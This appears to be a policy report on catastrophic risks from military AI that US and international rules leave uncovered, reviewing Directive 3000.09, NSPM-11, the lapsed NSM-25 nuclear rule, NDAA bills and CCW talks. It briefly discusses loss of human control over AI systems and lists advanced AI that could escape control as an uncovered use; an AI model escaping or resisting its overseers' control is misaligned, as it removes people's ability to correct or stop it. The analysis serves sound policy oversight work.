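# Catastrophic risks from military uses of AI that current policy does not cover

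## How to judge whether a military use of AI escapes policy and could end in catastrophe

Military artificial intelligence is software that does military work that used to need human perception or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in drone video or proposing what to strike. Automated weapons are much older than the current interest in AI. Militaries used torpedoes that homed on sound in the Second World War, and dozens of countries have long protected their warships with anti-missile guns that can fire on their own (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*). Machine-learning systems are newer. Engineers train them on data instead of writing explicit rules, and the systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike the training data. Several countries already use them in operations to advise commanders, according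 to Garcia (2026) in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*.

Judging a military use of AI requires asking both whether it falls outside existing rules and whether it could end in a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. These questions are separate, though people often conflate them. Software that predicts when army trucks need repair may have almost no rules of its own and very little capacity for harm. A nuclear warning system is governed by detailed procedures but could still contribute to a nuclear war.

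### Law, policy and doctrine

Law binds a state regardless of what its current leaders want. The international law of war comes from treaties and the settled practice of states, so no government can rewrite it alone. Making domestic law in the United States takes time because Congress must pass it, normally with the president's signature. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a bill must still pass both chambers after a panel approves it.

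Policy is what the executive orders its own people to do, and it can change quickly. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved it, and a successor could replace it the same way. The president can also order a change. NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 5, 2026 on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Policy can also lapse if officials don't act. The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was set to expire in November 2022 unless officials renewed it or certified it as current.

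Doctrine is the set of principles that teach forces how to fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, treat policy and doctrine as closely related but separate: policy "can direct, assign tasks, prescribe desired capabilities", while doctrine guides the use of forces in operations. The armed forces write their own doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in choosing targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites internal documents that Bloomberg obtained. Such a change needs no vote in Congress, and outsiders may learn of it only months later.

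### Weapons that select targets, and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or particular groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American flying munition, were semi-autonomous because a person piloted the munition and picked the target. The guidance system could then keep pursuing that target even if the radio link failed.

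A weapon's hardware alone does not determine whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. That procedure makes the drones semi-autonomous, and they would become autonomous if it were dropped. The definitions can also be hard to apply. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a specific formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to tell whether they are still attacking what the commander selected.

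A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends targets or courses of action, but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a recent example. Such software does not fire weapons, but it can influence what they are fired at, especially where users show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

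### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of nuclear use, war between major powers, or lasting loss of lawful human control over armed forces. Other definitions count the people harmed. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths, occurring over minutes to several years and across several regions of the world. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had earlier suggested that 10,000 deaths might be too few and 10 million would be enough. A 2024 Brookings Institution glossary, which US experts wrote for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts, includes among its tests permanent harm to a fifth of a nation's people, which would be nearly 70 million in the United States.

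A threshold based on the kind of event needs some defence, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, and neither toll reaches a million. Nuclear use still counts because it is likely to escalate. As Maas and colleagues point out, a state would rarely use one such weapon in isolation, and the US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people. War between major powers counts for a similar reason, since whoever starts one cannot rely on keeping it small.

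A terrible mistake can fall well short of the threshold for catastrophe. One strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). AI's role is disputed. Critics at a Washington hearing in September argued that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The strike did not lead to nuclear use or a war between major powers, so it falls below the threshold. That judgement is only about scale. The law of war protected each of those children, and a commander can answer for a single unlawful death. Such errors also matter to the larger risk, because the same mistake near another country's nuclear forces could have far worse consequences.

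Most of the ways an error could become a catastrophe involve escalation, the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody authorised, such as a malfunction or a false alarm. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that provokes a response the actor did not foresee. If a navy sends uncrewed vessels to watch a rival's missile submarines, and the rival takes this for preparation for a first strike, any escalation that follows is inadvertent, even though every machine worked. Usage varies in the literature. Maas and colleagues reserve "inadvertent" for nuclear use based on incorrect information, and they add catalytic escalation, in which a third party tricks two states into fighting each other.

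Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. A missile that veers off course does not qualify, because the failure ends when it lands. The Brookings Institution glossary also has an entry for an "out of control" military crisis. Part of that entry describes a different problem, in which governments cannot tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis or whether the other side's actions are intentional. Leaders can lose control of a crisis in this way even when all their software still responds to commands.

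A 2023 chapter by Maas and colleagues supplies much of the general framing, though it is best read as an earlier assessment. They treat military AI mostly as a contributor to existing dangers. They saw the greatest risk in the interaction of AI with nuclear arsenals, and thought drone swarms unlikely to kill enough people to cause a catastrophe in the near term. They also looked beyond AI in nuclear command itself, because a system in an electrical grid or an intelligence database could disrupt nuclear command without being connected to a launch order. The chapter's account of adoption is dated, since it relied on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that most military algorithms would go into areas such as logistics and training. AI has since moved into targeting, but the general framing does not depend on that forecast.

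### Four questions for every use

The same four questions apply to a targeting tool, a warning system or a swarm.

1. Does a rule cover it? The answer should name the rule, whether it is law, policy or doctrine, and who could change it.
2. How can it fail? The Department of Defense counts human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. To these one should add the case where the system works as intended and an adversary misreads it.
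3. What steps lead from the failure to catastrophe? If nobody can write the steps down, the claim of catastrophic risk is still only a worry. Some of the steps will have little to do with AI, such as how quickly a country can launch its missiles or whether rivals are talking to each other.
4. What would show the failure coming? Useful signs include near misses, a rise in false alarms after a software update, or operators who approve almost every recommendation within seconds. It matters who can see the sign and whether that person can halt the system.

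The lack of an AI-specific rule is not automatically a gap in policy, because the law of war governs attacks whatever tool is used, and commanders remain responsible for what they order. Directive 3000.09 holds the people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to that law. But the law of war mainly covers how forces conduct attacks and whom they may harm, and it sets no error rate for a warning system that informs a nuclear decision. Command responsibility also operates largely after the fact, through investigation and punishment, which would be worth very little after a nuclear exchange. Anyone who claims there is a gap should therefore be able to say what the general law leaves unconstrained.

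### Four kinds of policy gap

A policy gap is a use of AI that no rule covers, or that a rule fails to constrain because it is too vague, is not binding, or cannot be checked. The four kinds of gap below are this report's own classification, and a single use can fit more than one.

Some uses fall outside a rule's scope. For example, Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would classify "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for warfare in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions. Garcia observes that, internationally, some applications fall under several frameworks and others under none.

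Other uses fall under a rule whose key term has no agreed definition. US policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but deliberately leaves "appropriate" vague. The US mission to the United Nations argued in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances, which is a fair point about a standard meant to cover both a ship's defensive gun and a long-range drone. But it means two officials can disagree about whether the same weapon meets the standard and both be in compliance.

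A military use of AI can also escape policy when a rule that covered it is withdrawn. NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, the previous president's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, so a safeguard that existed only in NSM-25 no longer binds anyone, even if older briefings cite it. A replacement opens a gap only where the new text drops a constraint that no other rule supplies, and finding such a gap requires reading both texts.

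The last kind is a promise nobody can check. More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which Garcia describes as voluntary and without enforcement. States also keep their AI capabilities secret. When only the operating procedure requires a human to approve each strike, as with the Altius, an inspector who examines the drone still can't tell whether its owner will follow that procedure in a war.

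### Estimating a chain of steps

The third question invites a number. The usual method is to break the path into steps and multiply conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Take a false alarm (F) that an analyst fails to catch (A), that a second, automated check also fails to catch (B), that leads to a conventional strike (S) and finally to nuclear use (N). With the vertical bar read as "given":

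P(N) = P(F) × P(A | F) × P(B | F, A) × P(S | F, A, B) × P(N | F, A, B, S)

In an invented example, the false alarm has a 20 percent chance of occurring in a year. Each of two checks misses 5 percent of false alarms, one that both checks miss leads to a strike 10 percent of the time, and a strike leads to nuclear use 2 percent of the time. The annual probability of nuclear use by this route is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02, or one in a million.

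That result may be badly wrong. Suppose the analyst and the automated check rely on the same data feed. An adversary has corrupted the feed in 4 percent of false alarms, and both checks miss all of these. In the other 96 percent, each check misses one alarm in a hundred, independently of the other. Each check still shows a miss rate of about 5 percent when tested separately, but both miss the same false alarm in about 4 percent of cases, rather than the quarter of one percent obtained by multiplying their miss rates. The annual risk rises to about 16 in a million.

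The formula is correct, but 5 percent was the wrong value to enter for the second check, which has about an 81 percent chance of failing when the analyst has already failed. People often make this mistake because they only have tests of single components. The most worrying shared cause of failure is a crisis, which can raise several terms in the formula at once by making false alarms more likely, shortening the time for checking and making leaders readier to believe the worst.

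Extra safeguards do not reliably lower the risk either. Maas and colleagues argue that an added fail-safe can sometimes raise the overall risk, because it makes the system more complex and opaque and can encourage automation bias. They draw on normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will produce accidents however carefully people design them. They also report that researchers estimate the risk of nuclear war by combining the historical frequency of close calls with expert judgement. These estimates remain extremely uncertain because there has never been an all-out nuclear war to check them against.

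A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, and a full estimate would have to add up every route, including those nobody has thought of. The product is therefore a poor forecast. It is more useful for comparing two designs of the same system, or for finding the step where a better check would reduce the risk most, as long as someone has first looked for an event that could defeat several checks at once.

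## What US rules cover

The best starting point for judging whether US rules cover a military use of AI is the rule that applies most directly. Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for particular kinds of weapon. NSPM-11 applies to almost all AI in national security, but in much more general terms. A few statutes also matter, and bills now in Congress could add to them.

### What Directive 3000.09 applies to

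The directive binds the whole Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, lethal or not, from design and testing through use in combat.

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace capabilities, systems that are not weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides manually.

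The directive has excluded cyber systems since 2012. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who then ran the office in charge of it, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed those systems. So an AI agent that attacks computer networks may well fall under some rule, but that rule may not limit its autonomy.

The exclusion of systems that are not weapons is harder to apply. A semi-autonomous weapon system can include software that identifies potential targets, alerts an operator to them or ranks selected targets. The directive's testing rules apply to that software if it is part of the weapon. But if similar software runs at a headquarters and sends its list to an officer, who then orders an ordinary air strike, it is apparently not a weapon system, so the directive does not apply. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS,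 argues for treating such software as a weapon system in its own right.

Suppose the navy has an uncrewed boat that follows submarines. While the boat carries only sonar, it is an unarmed platform and the directive does not apply. If the navy adds a torpedo and an operator picks each target, the boat becomes a semi-autonomous weapon system and must meet the directive's testing rules. If new software then lets the boat choose which submarine to attack, it becomes an autonomous weapon system, which normally needs approval from senior officials.

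But the unarmed boat might alarm a rival almost as much as the armed ones, because missile submarines rely mainly on staying hidden for protection. The directive sorts systems by who selects the target of an attack. That makes sense for a policy about unintended attacks, but it doesn't reliably identify which systems could contribute to a nuclear crisis.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

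The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, though people often think it does. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, uses "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" for autonomous weapons that a person can monitor and halt, and "human out of the loop" for full autonomy. US policy permits all three. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz told reporters at the release of the 2023 text that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

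According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment in this sense means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can therefore exercise it before launch by studying the area, setting a time limit and concluding that using the weapon there is lawful. The weapon may then find its own targets. According to a US government paper from August 2018, the appropriate level of human judgment can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

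The directive adds firmer conditions to this flexible phrase. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and must test the system again after software changes to confirm that the main safety features still work.

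None of these conditions includes a number. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. An under secretary is responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none.

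Deciding case by case what counts as "acceptable" may work for a short-range munition on an ordinary battlefield, but it is harder to defend for a weapon that operates near another country's nuclear forces, where even a very rare mistake could be unacceptable.

### The senior review

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon system twice, once before formal development begins and again before forces receive it for operational use. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it at the second.

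At the first review, the three officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and limits failures. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they need evidence that the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the data, the environment or how forces use the weapon.

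A weapon that met all of these conditions would be much less likely to hit the wrong thing. But the criteria do not require reviewers to consider escalation, including how a rival would interpret the weapon's presence or what might follow if it destroyed a lawful target at a bad moment. The criteria cover "possible adversary actions" only as a problem for the weapon's reliability. A weapon could therefore pass both reviews without anyone discussing the risk of inadvertent escalation.

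An approval carries over to later versions of a weapon unless the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. Engineers may retrain a machine-learning system many times, and each time somebody has to decide whether the changes add up to a substantial difference. A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a military department or agency asks for advice.

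### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as the targets are equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
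- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer

These weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing and human judgment. The Congressional Research Service says the review also applies to semi-autonomous systems, but the directive's text exempts them.

The defensive exemptions make sense because a ship's crew may have no time to pick out each incoming missile. But under the exemption for uncrewed vessels, no under secretary would have to approve autonomous weapons that defend an American drone ship patrolling a disputed strait. An operator must still be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, which could be difficult over a jammed or slow radio link.

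The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The waiver applies only to the review, so the weapon must still meet the testing rules and comply with the law of war. But it removes the only point at which senior officials outside the programme must agree, and an urgent need is most likely to arise in a crisis, when a mistake could do the most harm.

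Congress has mainly imposed reporting duties. The 2024 defence act requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act adds an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. These laws make it harder to weaken the review without Congress finding out, but they do not give Congress a vote on a waiver.

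Outsiders know very little about how the review has worked. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. An official who took questions in January 2023 would not comment on individual systems. This evidence is old and doesn't cover any weapons the Pentagon reviewed in secret, but it means that nobody outside government can point to a case where the review stopped or changed a weapon.

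Officials are now under pressure to approve requests quickly, at least for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated November 5, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews still go to the department's General Counsel. Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that the memo changes Directive 3000.09, and many weapons that defend bases would be exempt from senior review anyway. But the memo gives officials a reason to approve requests, since they have to explain only delays and denials.

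### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) broadly available to their staff. It also requires all AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This requirement is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to planning software, chatbots and unarmed vehicles as well as weapons.

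The memo defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results, and to correct the system when necessary. The definition doesn't specify who must be able to correct it or how quickly. An operator who can shut down a drone swarm within two seconds meets the definition, and perhaps so does an office that can fix a faulty planning tool by the end of the month. The standard becomes useful only once someone turns it into requirements for a particular system. The memo gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation, which could supply some of those requirements.

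A separate clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, or disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The worry is that a supplier could block military operations by switching off a targeting system in wartime. But the clause could also remove one way for outsiders to stop a system that has gone wrong.

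The Pentagon's 90-day deadline to revise Directive 3000.09 passed on September 3, 2026, and NSPM-11 requires annual reviews after that. The Pentagon had not published a revision by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to check a weapon against. It may have signed a revision without publishing it, since the 2024 defence act only requires it to inform the congressional committees. Anyone assessing an actual programme would need to ask the Pentagon's policy office which version is in force.

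The memo also called for a classified annex on unspecified "sensitive national security issues" by the same date. Any limits in the annex may bind officials, but outsiders can't rely on them or check whether anyone follows them. The public memo creates no rights enforceable in court.

Opinions differ on how much NSPM-11 changed. Nguyen and Horowitz assessed it separately for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz found more continuity than change and thought an update to the directive made sense, though he noted that its substance was still unknown. The privacy group EPIC was more critical, titling its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Horowitz oversaw the previous revision of the directive and wrote mostly about weapons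 and accountability, while EPIC focuses on civil liberties, so both may be right about different parts of the policy.

### What lapsed with NSM-25, and what the law still requires

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The main guidance was the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden White House published with NSM-25 in October 2024. The framework listed prohibited uses of AI. NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, because the framework existed to carry out NSM-25.

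The framework prohibited agencies from using AI in a way that removed a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This rule may be one source of the mistaken belief that Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop. The framework also prohibited using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

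Some of the framework's other prohibitions have counterparts in NSPM-11, which forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. The memo's general testing requirements and the law of war partly substitute for the casualty rule. The nuclear rule has no public replacement. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex might.

Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act remains in effect. In it, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. The section is more durable than anything in NSM-25 because a president cannot rescind it by memorandum.

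Section 1638 is also weaker than the rule that lapsed, because it is only a statement of policy, worded with "should". The old rule covered actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as executing it, so it applied to AI used to judge whether an attack is under way. Section 1638 is narrower, and protects the human role in execution much more clearly than the human role in warning. If a false alarm persuades a president to order a launch, human officers could carry out the order as the statute envisages.

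Existing nuclear procedures may keep people in all the important positions, but procedures can change, and no public rule on AI now clearly prevents a change in how warnings reach the president. This does not mean that the United States has handed nuclear decisions to software or plans to.

### Who sets the limits

Where public rules set no limits, a company can still impose them through its contracts. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions that barred the use of its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. NSPM-11 later required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to temporary exceptions.

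US law and policy allow autonomous weapons, so a contract for any lawful use allows them too. Anthropic's restriction was stricter than the law, so Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree on what the law says and still be in dispute. There is a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove a president but not a supplier. In Anthropic's favor, the executive branch both writes the weapons policy and judges its own compliance, and a company is not obliged to sell its product for every purpose a customer considers lawful.

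A vendor's refusal is a weak safeguard against catastrophe because it covers only one company's model under one contract, and the customer can buy from another vendor. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that Congress should have the authority to set the limits. Congress could set a limit that applies to every vendor and outlasts the current administration.

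### The bills for fiscal 2027

Congress usually makes defence policy through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it has passed every year since 1961. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on June 10, 2026. The draft's AI provisions, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee's base text, largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

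The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, people would have to be able to supervise covered systems, intervene and switch to manual control. The systems would also have to record the data and logic they use to select targets. Congress would write the directive's review process into law, so a deputy secretary could no longer abolish it alone. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

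The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which section 1638 does not do. The ban would not cover the targeting of nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to include in a separate bill. But the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House more favourable to industry and the Senate at times more rigid, though this judgement was about innovation policy in general. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only reached committee.

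On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page bill that it called the final version of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House and Senate still appeared to disagree on how to pass it, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

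The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover procurement and research, including autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The general rules on AI and nuclear launch, if they survived the negotiations, would more likely appear in later titles, as section 1638 did in the 2025 act. The opening titles therefore don't show whether those rules were kept or dropped. Until the bill becomes law, the Senate's provisions show what some legislators want but are not binding.

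### The administration's case

The administration's answer to much of this is that the United States already controls dangerous tools through the military chain of command. Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use at every level, with accountability running from elections through civilian leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Separate rules for each kind of software could blur that responsibility and might be outdated before officials finished writing them. According to the memo, rivals are adopting the same technology with little regard for human oversight.

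The case for NSPM-11's in-house testing is also stronger than critics sometimes allow. The people who know how an adversary jams a radio link, and who hold the classified data needed for a realistic test, mostly work inside the national security agencies. The Biden administration relied on voluntary testing of frontier models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body. NSPM-11 makes assurance a condition for the AI that agencies adopt, and calls for a test range and standard test methods. Horowitz, in Nguyen and Horowitz, considers the emphasis on human accountability right in principle and consistent with the memo that NSPM-11 replaced, but he doubts whether this administration will accept checks on its own power.

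This approach could well be enough for most military uses of AI. A commander who will answer for a bad strike has a reason to demand good software, and in-house testers can find faults that outsiders would miss. The approach is less convincing for rare events with enormous consequences. A commander may use a flawed warning system for a whole career without seeing it fail, so personal responsibility does little to reveal the flaw. Testing could reveal it if the testers have enough money and are free to report bad results. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

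Accountability also works better when officials know what they are accountable for. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs can be held to the directive's written criteria when approving a weapon. No equivalent public list exists for a model that advises a commander in a crisis, so after a failure it would be hard to tell negligence from bad luck.

### Coverage by type of use

The table is based on the public rules as of early December 2026. A use is "covered" if a binding rule sets conditions for that kind of use, "partly covered" if such a rule is weak or applies to only some of it, and "not covered" if only general duties apply, such as the law of war and NSPM-11's requirement that AI be controllable. Classified rules could change some entries.

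| Use | US coverage | Main rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons for attack | Covered | Directive 3000.09, with two senior reviews unless waived | The level of human judgment, the acceptable error rate, and escalation |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or deployed drones | Covered | Directive 3000.09, without senior review | Whether an operator can intervene in time |
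| Semi-autonomous weapons | Covered | Directive 3000.09, without senior review | How carefully the operator selects targets |
| Software that recommends targets | Partly covered | Directive 3000.09 if the software is part of a weapon; the 2026 targeting doctrine otherwise | Standards for separate software, and time for human checks |
| Language models that advise commanders in a crisis | Not covered | General duties only | Which questions a model may advise on, and how anyone should test its advice |
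| AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Partly covered | Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, a statement of policy | Any firm prohibition, which the Senate committee has only proposed |
| AI in nuclear warning and targeting | Not covered | General duties, plus nuclear procedures that are not specific to AI | A human role in informing the president, since the NSM-25 rule lapsed |
| Unarmed drones that track a rival's nuclear forces | Not covered | Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms | Where they may go, and how a rival might read their presence |
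| Autonomous forces that react to a rival's | Partly covered | Directive 3000.09, weapon by weapon | Interaction with the other side's systems |
| AI agents in offensive cyber operations | Partly covered | Separate cyber policies; Directive 3000.09 excludes them | Whether those policies limit autonomy |
| Other advanced AI systems that could escape human control | Not covered | NSPM-11's general controllability standard | Who must be able to stop the system, and how fast |

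## What international rules and other states' policies cover

US rules bind only US forces, but most catastrophic scenarios also involve a rival's forces. The general law of war applies to both sides, but all international agreements specifically on military AI are so far voluntary.

### The law of war

Three rules govern any attack. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the commander should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out all three in detail. The United States, India and Turkey have not joined that treaty, but the core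 of these rules is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty too.

These rules already constrain autonomous weapons. For example, a drone might be designed to attack any vehicle with a certain heat signature. A commander who sends it into a town needs good reason to believe it can distinguish an army truck from a bus. Without that, the attack is probably indiscriminate, even though software picks the individual targets. Cases like this support the view of governments that consider existing law sufficient.

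The rules are much less useful against escalation. Suppose two nuclear powers are already fighting a conventional war, and an autonomous drone destroys a remote radar that warns of missile attacks. The radar is a military object and no civilians live nearby, so the strike could satisfy all three rules. The radar's owner might still take the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Proportionality requires attackers to weigh the civilian harm from the strike itself but, on the usual reading, not possible enemy retaliation. The UN Charter restricts when states may use force, but it sets no standard for how reliable a weapon must be.

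### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

These reviews are a legal obligation for the protocol's parties, which include China and Russia. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reminded delegates in Geneva in March that the reviews are a legal obligation, but whether states outside the protocol have the same duty is disputed. In September, Turkey said it would review weapons only under its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, whether or not the law requires it.

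Advisory software can escape legal review under Article 36 because it may not count as a means or method of warfare. Suppose a headquarters buys a program that ranks possible targets, and an officer uses the list to order an air strike. Lawyers approved the aircraft and the bomb years ago, but they may regard the program as office software. A careful state could still review it on the grounds that software which shapes who gets attacked is part of a method of warfare. Article 36 does not make clear whether such software is covered, so each state decides for itself and has no duty to publish the result.

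Software can also change after its review. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not define how much change makes an old weapon new, so retrained models pose the same problem for it as for the Pentagon's senior review. An enemy can make a model less accurate without changing its code, for example by disguising vehicles in ways the training data did not include.

### The UN expert group's text

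The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had a mandate to work on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), so states did not have to agree in advance whether the result would be binding. The group adopted a non-binding text on September 4, 2026.

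The text concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described these as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Before the group adopted the final version, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to base it on a weapon's purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript. The Altius drone therefore apparently qualifies even when an operator approves every strike.

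The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category of targets. The definition excludes a weapon that attacks only a particular tank formation that personnel have identified themselves, but it includes a weapon that is given the category "tanks" and finds its own targets.

The definition excludes unarmed drones and programs that only recommend targets, because neither engages a target. The convention covers only conventional weapons, so the talks do not deal with nuclear forces.

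According to the chair's summary, the text restates the law of war and calls for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with it. It also lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. But the group removed several provisions near the end of the negotiations. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post investigation into the changes. According to the Post, US and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of two requirements on the final day: that weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people review AI-chosen targets before a strike.

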